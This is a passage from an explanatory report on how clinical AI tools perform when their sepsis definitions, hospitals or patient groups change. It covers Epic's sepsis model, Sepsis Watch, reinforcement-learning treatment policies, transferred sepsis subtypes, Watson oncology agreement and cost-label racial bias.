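In the Mass General Brigham study, Dutta and colleagues checked one set of scores from a retrained model against three official definitions of sepsis. The model scored patients silently in 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, so no alert could influence their care.

| Definition | Main purpose | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
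|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Sepsis-3 identifies patients with a suspected infection who are at high risk of dying. Its criteria for suspected infection are broad, so it includes some patients who turn out not to have one. The US agency that runs Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge whether hospitals gave the recommended care in time. SEP-1 relies on older criteria for inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, together with organ failure. The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases consistently from electronic records across many hospitals. It requires several days of antibiotics as well as organ failure, which excludes patients whose doctors soon stopped suspecting infection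 but also means it can't be used at the bedside on the first day.

The definitions select quite different patients. There were 5,832 sepsis encounters under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under SEP-1, so at least 3,466 met only the Sepsis-3 definition.

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3. This may be because patients met SEP-1 later, which gave the model more hours of readings. The typical patient met SEP-1 at 5.8 hours after arrival, Sepsis-3 at 4.1 hours and the Adult Sepsis Event at 1.7 hours, and the AUROCs fall in the same order. Dutta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

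Precision (positive predictive value) was highest under Sepsis-3. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision as the cutoff moves from very strict to very loose. It depends heavily on how common the condition is, because a model that ranked patients at random would score about the same as the prevalence. The model's 0.24 for Sepsis-3 is about 8 times that baseline, its 0.16 for SEP-1 about 13 times, and its 0.11 for the Adult Sepsis Event about 6 times. Precision is therefore highest under Sepsis-3 largely because more patients meet that definition. For the staff who answer the alerts, however, the share of flagged patients who are septic matters regardless of the baseline.

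Few of the flagged patients had sepsis under any definition. The cutoff that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3 was 9. At that cutoff, the model caught 82.4% of the cases but flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis. No cutoff brought the positive predictive value above 50%.

A hospital could thus report an AUROC of either 0.94 or 0.85 for the same scores on the same patients. That difference is almost as large as the one between Michigan and MetroHealth, so an AUROC for a sepsis model means little without the definition used to calculate it.

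### Scores from before clinicians acted

The first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues excluded scores recorded after doctors began to act. Both 2026 studies tried a similar analysis on the second version.

At the four health systems, the researchers moved the end point earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80 at Michigan, from 0.85 to 0.82 in Oregon, from 0.90 to 0.89 at Emory and from 0.92 to 0.90 at MetroHealth. Correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site. This is the best evidence that the new version does more than reflect doctors' suspicions, although the short emergency visits make the task easier than the one Kamran's team set.

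The Mass General Brigham results are harder to interpret. When the researchers kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for the other two definitions. Much of that stability arises because they dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already dropped most of the scores this check was meant to remove.

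A lactate order is not part of Sepsis-3, so using only scores from before the first lactate order is a more demanding test. Under this restriction, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant degradation under any definition, which is consistent with the results for cultures and antibiotics but not with this drop.

The fall may not be entirely due to the model's use of doctors' behavior. The area under the precision-recall curve rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be unexpected if the model had only lost information. The check may have left a sicker group of patients in which sepsis was more common. That would explain both changes, since such patients are harder to rank but a flag is more often right. Even so, 0.75 is probably closer than 0.89 to the performance a doctor would see in patients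 who already look ill enough for a lactate test.

### What retraining repairs

Local retraining may not account for the whole improvement, because Epic changed the type of model, the label and some inputs at the same time. All four systems in the February study had retrained the model, so nobody could compare it with an untouched copy. On the same patients, the second version's AUROC still varied by 0.10 between the four systems, down from 0.19 for the first version.

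Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without any local training at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals in the Boston area. Their study is the closest thing to a control group for the retrained models. In 31,951 hospitalizations, the model reached an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the retrained models. At a sensitivity of 62%, its positive predictive value was 14.5%. The retrained model at Mass General Brigham, also in the Boston area, had an AUROC of 0.89 and a positive predictive value of 20% at 60% sensitivity, even though sepsis was slightly less common there. These results are consistent with a modest benefit from retraining, but the comparison is rough because the two teams measured organ failure differently and used different rules to choose which scores to count.

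The Tufts study also gives a reason to distrust all of these AUROCs, which are calculated from one score per patient, usually the highest. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because a false alert early in the stay could suppress a correct one later. Mass General Brigham's model reached 0.84 over the same eight-hour window. Local training may explain some of the difference, but the method may too. The Tufts team compared patients at the same hour of their stay, whereas pooling all hours also raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores early on, when most sepsis begins.

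Retraining has a clear purpose where hospitals differ in their laboratories, record-keeping or mix of patients. If nurses at one hospital record breathing rates carelessly, the refitted trees will give those rates less weight. If most patients are elderly, the model can learn what is normal at that age. Retraining has to be repeated when these things change. The Mass General Brigham team found no decline over less than six months, but that is weak evidence of how the model will perform over the next few years.

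Local retraining also fits the model to local habits. Suppose two hospitals each admit 100 patients with identical readings, including newly failing kidneys and a slight fever, and 25 patients in each group have an infection. Doctors at the first hospital order cultures and antibiotics for 40 of the 100 patients, and doctors at the second for 10. Under Sepsis-3, the hospitals will then record 40 and 10 cases of sepsis. After retraining, the first hospital's model will estimate such patients' risk at 40%, and the second's at 10%. The higher estimate will encourage doctors at the first hospital to keep overtreating, and the lower one will reassure doctors at the second about patients they are already missing.

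Both models would look perfectly calibrated in a local validation that used the same label, because the doctors' habits would have shaped the labels in both the training data and the test data. To find the error, the hospitals would need evidence that does not depend on who got antibiotics, such as a review of untreated patients' records by outside doctors, or a count of how many untreated patients later came back with a serious infection.

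## Sepsis tools moved between hospitals and countries

A sepsis model can do well at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Duke University in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch from its own patients' records, and the model later ranked patients accurately at four emergency departments in Ohio. Researchers have also moved sepsis predictions, treatment advice and a set of disease subtypes across the Atlantic, with more mixed results.

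### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke's team first wrote its own definition of sepsis, using only data available in the record during the patient's hospital stay. It then trained a neural network to estimate a patient's chance of meeting that definition within the next 4 hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the training data covered about 42,000 hospital stays. The model updates its estimate every hour, using fixed facts, such as earlier illnesses, and changing ones, such as blood results, vital signs and drugs given. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, also tested the model on Duke patients from a later period.

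More than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis, as Duke defines it. No hospital in the Epic studies reported a share that high, so Duke may define sepsis broadly, its admitted patients may be unusually sick, or both.

Summa Health, a nonprofit system in northeast Ohio, has two emergency departments that belong to hospitals and two that stand alone. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran the model on 205,005 visits to these departments by 101,584 people in 2020 and 2021. They excluded visits shorter than an hour and used only the first 36 hours of each remaining visit, according to an earlier version, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, even though the test years included the start of the COVID-19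 pandemic.

These are very good results, but, as in the four-system Epic study, the task was easier because many emergency patients go home within hours. The area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision) was only 0.177 to 0.252, compared with 0.24 for the retrained Epic model at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3. Most alarms at Summa would therefore probably have been false at any cutoff that caught a large share of the cases.

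As at Mass General Brigham, someone also had to match each input to the hospital's own records and check that units and drug names meant the same thing as at Duke. A mistake here can make a good model predict badly. The reported AUROCs suggest that the team matched the inputs correctly, but the next hospital would have to do its own matching.

The test used old records, so no alert reached a doctor. At Duke, clinicians, administrators and data scientists had designed a routine for acting on the scores, including a web application that lists the patients. A community hospital would need its own staff to watch that list and respond. The model's inputs also include drugs given, so its scores may partly reflect doctors' suspicions of sepsis, as the first Epic model's did. Valan and colleagues call for studies of the model in live use. Most of them worked at Duke, and five had written software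 licensed to Cohere Med, which employed two others, so a test by an unconnected group would also be useful.

### Predictions across intensive care databases

Intensive care is a harder setting, because nearly every patient is very ill. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, combined 156,309 stays from five databases, three in the US and one each in Switzerland and the Netherlands. They analyzed one US database separately because it recorded only 35 of the 59 measurements they wanted. They trained a separate neural network on each of the remaining four databases to warn of sepsis in the next 6 hours, then tested it on the other three.

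To make the records comparable, the researchers converted units, removed values that an intensive care doctor considered impossible, reduced the data to hourly readings and compared the distribution of each measurement across the databases. They also excluded antibiotics, fluids and blood pressure drugs from the inputs, so that the model could not rely on signs that a doctor had already started treatment.

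The labels were harder to match than the measurements. The Swiss database had none of the cultures that Sepsis-3 normally relies on and one US database had few, so the team used repeated antibiotics as the sign of suspected infection instead. It then checked this substitute in the two databases that allowed both methods. In the Boston records, 69% of patients who met either definition met both. In Amsterdam the overlap was only 42%, because most patients there had come for surgery and surgeons often give antibiotics to prevent infection. Among Amsterdam patients who had not come for surgery, it was 78%. Repeated antibiotics can therefore indicate suspected infection in one hospital and routine surgical care in another.

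Moor and colleagues made predictions for a new database by running the models trained on the other three and taking the highest score at each hour. They set the share of patients with sepsis at 17% in every database so that differences in prevalence would not affect the comparison.

| | Database that trained the model | New database, using the other models together |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.76 |
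| Positive predictive value at 80% sensitivity | 39% | 29% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

False alarms rose from 1.5 to about 2.4 for each correct one, a loss of precision that Moor and colleagues describe as minor, and the warnings came less than half as far ahead. The loss at any given hospital may be larger, because the researchers excluded US hospitals with little recorded sepsis. They reasonably suspected that those hospitals' records were incomplete, but a hospital with incomplete records might still buy a model.

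Combining the scores of several models worked at least as well as using the best single one, which helps because a hospital cannot know in advance which foreign model will suit its patients. Training one new model on all the other databases' records worked no better than combining scores, so hospitals could share models and keep their patients' records private. In the final version of the study, published in 2023, retraining on 10% of a new site's patients raised the average AUROC from 0.761 to 0.807, recovering about half of the loss.

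*Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, a larger study of 334,812 stays, also found that training on several sources did about as well as training on the best single source. It covered death and kidney injury as well as sepsis, and in the worst cases the AUROC fell by 0.20 at a new hospital. The same researchers explain that this may happen because a model can learn to look for the tests its first hospital orders for suspected infection instead of the biology of sepsis. Leaving treatments out of the model's inputs does not fully prevent this. Moor's models also received counts of how often staff had measured each variable, and the timing of laboratory tests was informative.

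Moving a sepsis model to another country may matter less than one would expect. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, a 2026 study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, cites earlier results for models trained in Boston. Their AUROC fell by 0.07 in a Swiss database and 0.09 in a Dutch one, but by 0.10 in another American database.

The Berlin team then applied the Boston models to 40,132 stays in its own intensive care units, without retraining, and the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. At a cutoff that caught 80% of sepsis cases, a patient without sepsis would have set off an alarm about every four hours in Boston and every two hours in Berlin. Part of the gap in AUROC arose because the Boston figure included many easy-to-classify hours just before healthy patients went home. When the researchers compared patients at the same point in their stay,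 the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. Berlin's data also lacked culture records, so some of the remaining gap may come from how sepsis was labeled.

The researchers suggest that the models had also partly learned general signs of poor health or patterns peculiar to Boston, rather than signs of sepsis. In Boston the models could still tell the two groups apart up to 100 hours before sepsis began, when there should be little sign of it, but in Berlin their performance that early fell toward chance.

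### How a program learns treatment from past doctors

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of severe sepsis with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, but too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and doctors disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Several research groups have tried to find better doses with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to a reward.

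The best-known example is the AI Clinician. Its developers used the records of 17,083 Boston patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They divided each stay into 4-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. Such programs commonly choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar program that gets its reward only at the end, if the patient survives.

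The software estimates a value Q for every action a in every state s:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × the highest Q available in the next state].

Here r is any reward received in the current block, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The software starts with rough guesses for Q and corrects them by going through the records repeatedly, which carries information about survival back to the estimates for earlier doses. The resulting policy recommends the action with the highest Q in each state.

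Suppose survival is worth 1, γ is 1, and after the next block a patient is in either a better condition, worth 0.8, or a worse one, worth 0.6. In the records, patients who got a lot of fluid reached the better condition half the time, so that action is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Patients who got less fluid and an early vasopressor reached it 90% of the time, so that action is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. The policy will therefore recommend less fluid and an early vasopressor even if most doctors gave a lot of fluid, but the records contain no evidence about doses that nobody tried.

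A sepsis tool can also learn the wrong effect of a treatment from hospital records. If doctors gave extra fluid mainly to patients who looked worse in ways nobody recorded, fluid will seem harmful even when it helps. Doctors at another hospital may notice different things, so the error may differ there.

### The Boston policy in Amsterdam

In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment* (2020), Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues trained a policy of this kind on the Boston records, using a neural network to estimate Q, and then applied it to an Amsterdam intensive care database. The patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between the two, but in both places the policy had a better estimated outcome than the doctors' decisions. It recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than the doctors gave. The researchers also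 inspected its advice at different stages of sepsis and found that it started treatment when it should and adjusted the dose to how ill the patient was.

No Amsterdam patient received this treatment, so the claim that it is "better" is entirely an estimate. Researchers can usually check a sepsis prediction against the patient's record, because the patient either met the definition or did not. But if a policy recommends a dose that the doctor did not give, the record contains only the result of the doctor's dose.

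Researchers try to get around this with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how they would have done under another. One approach relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy being tested recommends, and gives extra weight to those whose treatment was unusual. Patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout become scarce as the number of decisions grows. If doctors chose the recommended dose 40% of the time, independently in each block, they would follow the policy through ten blocks for about 1 in 10,000 patients (0.4¹⁰), or about two in 17,083. The alternative is to fit a second model that predicts the outcomes of doses nobody gave, but the estimate then depends on that model's accuracy.

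Neither method removes the effect of what doctors knew but did not record. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, concludes that most of these recommendations should count as hypotheses to test. Comparing mortality by how closely doctors' doses matched the recommended ones is simpler but has the same weakness. For the program with the survival reward, estimated mortality was lowest where the doses matched. But as with Watson in Qingdao, the doctors may have departed from the recommendation mainly in difficult cases.

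A hospital that adopts such a policy also adopts its makers' choice of reward, which defines what counts as a good result. A policy that counts only survival may differ from one that also counts lasting organ damage, and families and doctors in different countries may weigh these outcomes differently. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues (2024) later judged policies by rewards other than the ones used to select them, and 44% of those that had looked good at first did worse.

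A later test moved the AI Clinician from intensive care to the emergency department, where doctors make many of the first decisions about sepsis. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked whether emergency department data were adequate for such a model, and their title, *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, indicates that they ran into difficulties. Newly arrived patients often have few test results, while the AI Clinician learned from closely monitored patients.

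Newer programs are still difficult to evaluate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) uses language models to advise on treatment, but it still compares the policies over a grid of 25 actions and estimates their value from old records.

### Four American subtypes in Stockholm, Oslo and Oxford

Sepsis varies so much between patients that researchers have looked for subtypes that might need different treatments. In 2019, a US project called SENECA sorted 20,189 emergency patients into four subtypes. Alpha patients were younger and had the least organ damage. Beta patients were older, with more chronic illness and kidney trouble. Gamma patients had more inflammation and fever, and delta patients had low blood pressure, high lactate and signs of liver damage.

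SENECA used k-means clustering, which needs no labels. The software treats each patient as a point whose position depends on 29 variables, such as age, temperature and blood results. It places four centers among the points, assigns each patient to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the software will produce that many even if the data has no natural divisions.

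In June 2026, *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, by Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues, repeated the procedure on 30,865 emergency cases in Stockholm, 15,575 in Oxford and 1,806 in Oslo. The team used the same admission criteria and nearly the same variables, and SENECA's researchers gave them access to the original models. They assigned each patient to a phenotype twice, once with the American cluster centers and once with centers calculated from the data of the patient's own city.

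The two assignments often differed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford. Agreement among the European cities was also low. When the researchers sorted Stockholm's patients by all four sets of centers, only 41% fell into the same group every time.

The share of patients who died within 28 days shows what survived the move.

| Group matched to | SENECA | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
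|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Beta | 5% | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| Gamma | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| Delta | 32% | 33% | 21% | 44% |

The first group had the lowest mortality everywhere and the last had the highest, but the middle two swapped ranks in Oxford and, narrowly, in Oslo. The consistent ranking of the first and last groups is weak support for the subtypes, because almost any grouping based on blood pressure, lactate and organ function will separate mild cases from severe ones, and doctors already have severity scores. The subtypes would have been valuable if they had identified different kinds of sepsis, but the features of gamma, for example, appeared in three different groups in the European data.

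Differences between American and European patients probably don't explain all of this. Blood pressure, kidney and liver results were broadly similar in all four datasets. Yoon and colleagues point out that k-means can give different results on different runs, and that four may be the wrong number of groups. In SENECA's data, 21 of the 29 variables were missing for more than a fifth of patients, and software had filled in the gaps. Patients in different health systems may also arrive at different stages of the illness. Two earlier studies found that sepsis subtypes were unstable even within one site.

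Each site also rescaled its measurements around its own average before grouping the patients. A lactate level far above average in one hospital may be ordinary in another with sicker patients, so two people with identical results could be placed in different groups. Clustering two random halves of Stockholm's patients separately would help to distinguish these explanations. If the halves disagreed as much as Stockholm and SENECA did, the method would explain the disagreement more than the move would.

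*Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* derived sepsis subtypes from intensive care patients in Amsterdam and checked them against patients in Boston.

### Scores, treatments and categories

The four main tests measured different things, so their numbers do not form a single ranking.

| What moved | From and to | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (Sepsis Watch) | Duke to four Ohio emergency departments | AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, in a fairly easy population |
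| Risk score (Moor and colleagues) | Between US, Swiss and Dutch intensive care databases | AUROC of 0.76, down from 0.85, with later warnings |
| Treatment policy (Roggeveen and colleagues) | Boston to Amsterdam | An estimated advantage over doctors, untested on patients |
| Disease subtypes (SENECA) | US to Stockholm, Oslo and Oxford | The mildest and most severe groups, but little agreement on who belongs where |

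The risk scores have the best evidence, partly because they are the easiest to check. A new hospital can run a score without showing it to clinicians and compare it with what happened to its own patients. The sepsis labels still need care, but doctors can check them by reviewing a sample of records.

A silent run at an Amsterdam hospital would show only how often its doctors disagree with the Boston policy. To find out which is right, the hospital would have to give some patients the recommended doses, ideally in a randomized trial. Subtypes need a trial too, since they matter only if patients in different groups respond differently to a treatment. The researchers would first have to choose between Swedish and American cluster centers, because many Stockholm patients would change groups, and perhaps treatments, depending on which the software used.

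## How performance differs between patient groups

A tool can perform well on average across a hospital's patients and still perform poorly for some of them. Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of cases in a group that makes up 90% of a hospital's septic patients, but only 40% of cases in the other 10%. Its overall sensitivity is 76%, so the failure in the smaller group is very hard to detect from the average.

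A model can perform worse for some patient groups than for others because a small group supplies few training examples. Fitting a model means reducing its total error, and errors on a few patients hardly change the total. The disease may also look different in some people; an old person with a serious infection, for example, may never develop a fever. The labels may also record worse past care for some patients than for others.

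### Watson's agreement by stage, age and fitness

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Zhou and colleagues compared how often Watson's recommendations matched those of tumor boards for stage I to III cancers and for stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs. The P value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if stage had no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

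| Cancer | Green or amber, stages I–III / IV | P | Green only, stages I–III / IV | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 91% / 75% | <0.0001 | 60% / 42% | <0.0001 |
| Breast | 91% / 82% | 0.001 | 63% / 53% | 0.37 |
| Stomach | 69% / 42% | 0.07 | 39% / 16% | 0.01 |
| Lung | 63% / 91% | 0.08 | 27% / 43% | 0.18 |
| All cancers | 86% / 81% | 0.20 | 56% / 44% | 0.08 |

Agreement was significantly lower in stage IV for colorectal cancer on both measures, for breast cancer when amber options counted as agreement, and for stomach cancer when only green options counted. The other differences in the table were not significant, including the higher agreement in stage IV lung cancer, which the paper's abstract wrongly reports as significant. But a nonsignificant result does not rule out a difference between stages. The stomach cancer rates in the first column differ by 27 percentage points, and the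 comparison had only 107 patients.

Zhou and colleagues could compare age and fitness only for colorectal cancer. They used two Korean studies and counted only green options. Both differences were statistically significant. The odds of agreement (agreements divided by disagreements) were about 4 times as high for patients under 70 as for older patients (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14, P = 0.03). The odds were 1.6 times as high for fully active patients as for those with some limits on their activity (P = 0.003).

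Local doctors' caution with frail patients probably explains part of this. Doctors in Shanghai and Bangkok thought some of the chemotherapy Watson recommended for patients aged 75 or over was too aggressive. For lung cancer, Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiation at the same time, but Chinese doctors often gave one after the other because many of their patients could not tolerate both at once.

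Doctors can also be too cautious, and a fit 72-year-old may miss a useful treatment because of a local habit. Agreement rates don't show whether the doctors' caution was justified. They may also exaggerate the conflict, since Watson may have listed the milder treatment as amber. The larger Korean study combined amber options with red and unlisted ones, so its results can't show whether this happened. In stage IV, disagreement may instead reflect the fact that some newer drugs were not sold in China. A blinded panel that reported its verdicts by age, or data on survival and side effects in patients over 70, would be much better evidence about the quality of the advice.

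### How easy visits raise the AUROC

The performance of sepsis models differs greatly depending on how the patient entered the hospital. Dutta and colleagues broke down the results of the retrained second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

| Route | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit without admission | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
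| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted after planned surgery | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| All encounters | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

About three-quarters of the sepsis cases were in patients admitted from the emergency department, and the AUROC for this group was only 0.75. The overall AUROC is much higher because 70% of the patients without sepsis were emergency visitors the hospital did not admit, and a model can easily rank a patient with a minor injury, such as a sprained ankle, as lower risk than one with failing kidneys.

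A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model ranks a septic patient above 75% of the other admitted patients and above 95% of the people who go home. The 95% is an assumption, since the study does not report it. If 70% of patients without sepsis go home, the AUROC is

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.89.

The same model would have an AUROC of 0.81 at a hospital where only 30% of patients go home, and 0.92 at one where 85% do. Its ability to pick out septic patients among those admitted would be the same at all three hospitals.

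In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. It was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median visit lasted about five hours or less, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours in Oregon. The mix of patients could therefore explain much of the difference in AUROC. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Oregon had a higher AUROC than Michigan despite longer stays and more sepsis.

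Another likely reason is that sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of Emory's cases but only 39% of Michigan's. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be more complex and harder to predict. Separate results for emergency departments, wards and intensive care would have helped to test both explanations, but the study did not report them.

In a comparison at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the decline to "risk compression", meaning that nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so their risks are close together and hard to rank. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a 2026 single-institution study, found a similar pattern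 in individual measurements. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from differences in the number of patients, since a weak association is easier to detect in a larger group.

A lower AUROC does not necessarily make alerts less useful. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced cutoff was 18, and 19.5% of those it flagged had sepsis, compared with 11.4% at the overall cutoff of 9. But the cutoff of 18 also flagged 36% of these patients, which is a lot of work for staff. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for its wards should ask for results on admitted patients, because the overall AUROC is a poor measure of performance in that group.

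### Race, sex and age

At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. It was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients. It was also higher for Hispanic patients (0.92) than for non-Hispanic patients (0.89). These differences are small and could come from the mix of patients in each group. Sepsis was less common in Black patients (2.1%) than in White patients (3.3%), perhaps because more of their visits were for minor problems. The higher AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model serves Black patients better.

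The four-system study's fairness audit compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients had higher sepsis rates, and the model's performance closely followed the sepsis rate. The researchers found no major departures from this pattern that would suggest an independent effect of these characteristics. This is reassuring about how the model ranks patients within each group. But the audit did not compare the share of cases the model would catch in each group at the hospital's cutoff, which matters more to a patient with sepsis.

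The Tufts study tested the model without local training and shows how much the two measures can differ. Tuttle and colleagues used a single cutoff of 25 for all patients.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model had its highest AUROC in the youngest group but missed almost two-thirds of that group's sepsis cases. Young patients with sepsis usually scored higher than other young people, but often below the cutoff of 25. Among patients over 69, the model caught a larger share of cases but also flagged about a third of those without sepsis. A lower cutoff for younger patients would catch more of their cases but also cause more false alarms.

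Results by sex and race varied less. The AUROC was 0.86 for both sexes, but the model detected 65% of cases in men and 59% in women, a difference just small enough to be due to chance. It detected 63% of cases in White patients, 60% in Black patients and 59% in Asian patients.

Other models have shown clearer gaps. *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* tested 16 models that predict death, and most of them did significantly worse for Asian and Hispanic patients. Performance also fell for Spanish speakers. Hospitals record deaths reliably, so a shortage of examples or less complete records seem likelier causes than bad labels.

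Some studies discuss race without testing whether accuracy differs by race. In the two Houston emergency departments that used the first Epic model, 59% of patients were Hispanic and 26% were Black. Ostermayer and colleagues thought that racial differences had probably affected the alert's accuracy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it and reported only sepsis rates for each group.

### When cost stands in for need

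The best-known case of an unequal label comes from a program that offers extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the commercial algorithm that a large US academic hospital used to select patients for the program. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

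The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their later costs and health. The algorithm predicted costs almost equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs were about $35,500 for Black patients and $34,100 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses do not fully explain the gap.

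Healthcare costs depend on how much care patients receive as well as how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

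A simulation estimated the effect on enrollment by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In practice, doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each score level.

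The team then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tested a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

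Later work has looked for ways to detect or reduce this bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept future cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. In a synthetic version of the hospital's data, the model with fewer inputs identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who gets care, so leaving it out can improve a prediction of need.

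*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels, and reports that it could identify the less biased label from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But someone still has to propose a better label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, because cost is a well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

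### Small groups and missing cases

A subgroup test can easily miss a real difference if it has few cases. The 60% sensitivity for Black patients at Tufts comes from 77 sepsis cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 49% to 70%. At Mass General Brigham, the "multiracial or other" group, which included Native American and Pacific Islander patients, had only 36 cases. Pooling different groups gives a larger sample but can hide a problem that affects only one of them. Subgroups defined by age, sex and race together, such as older Black women, have even fewer cases.

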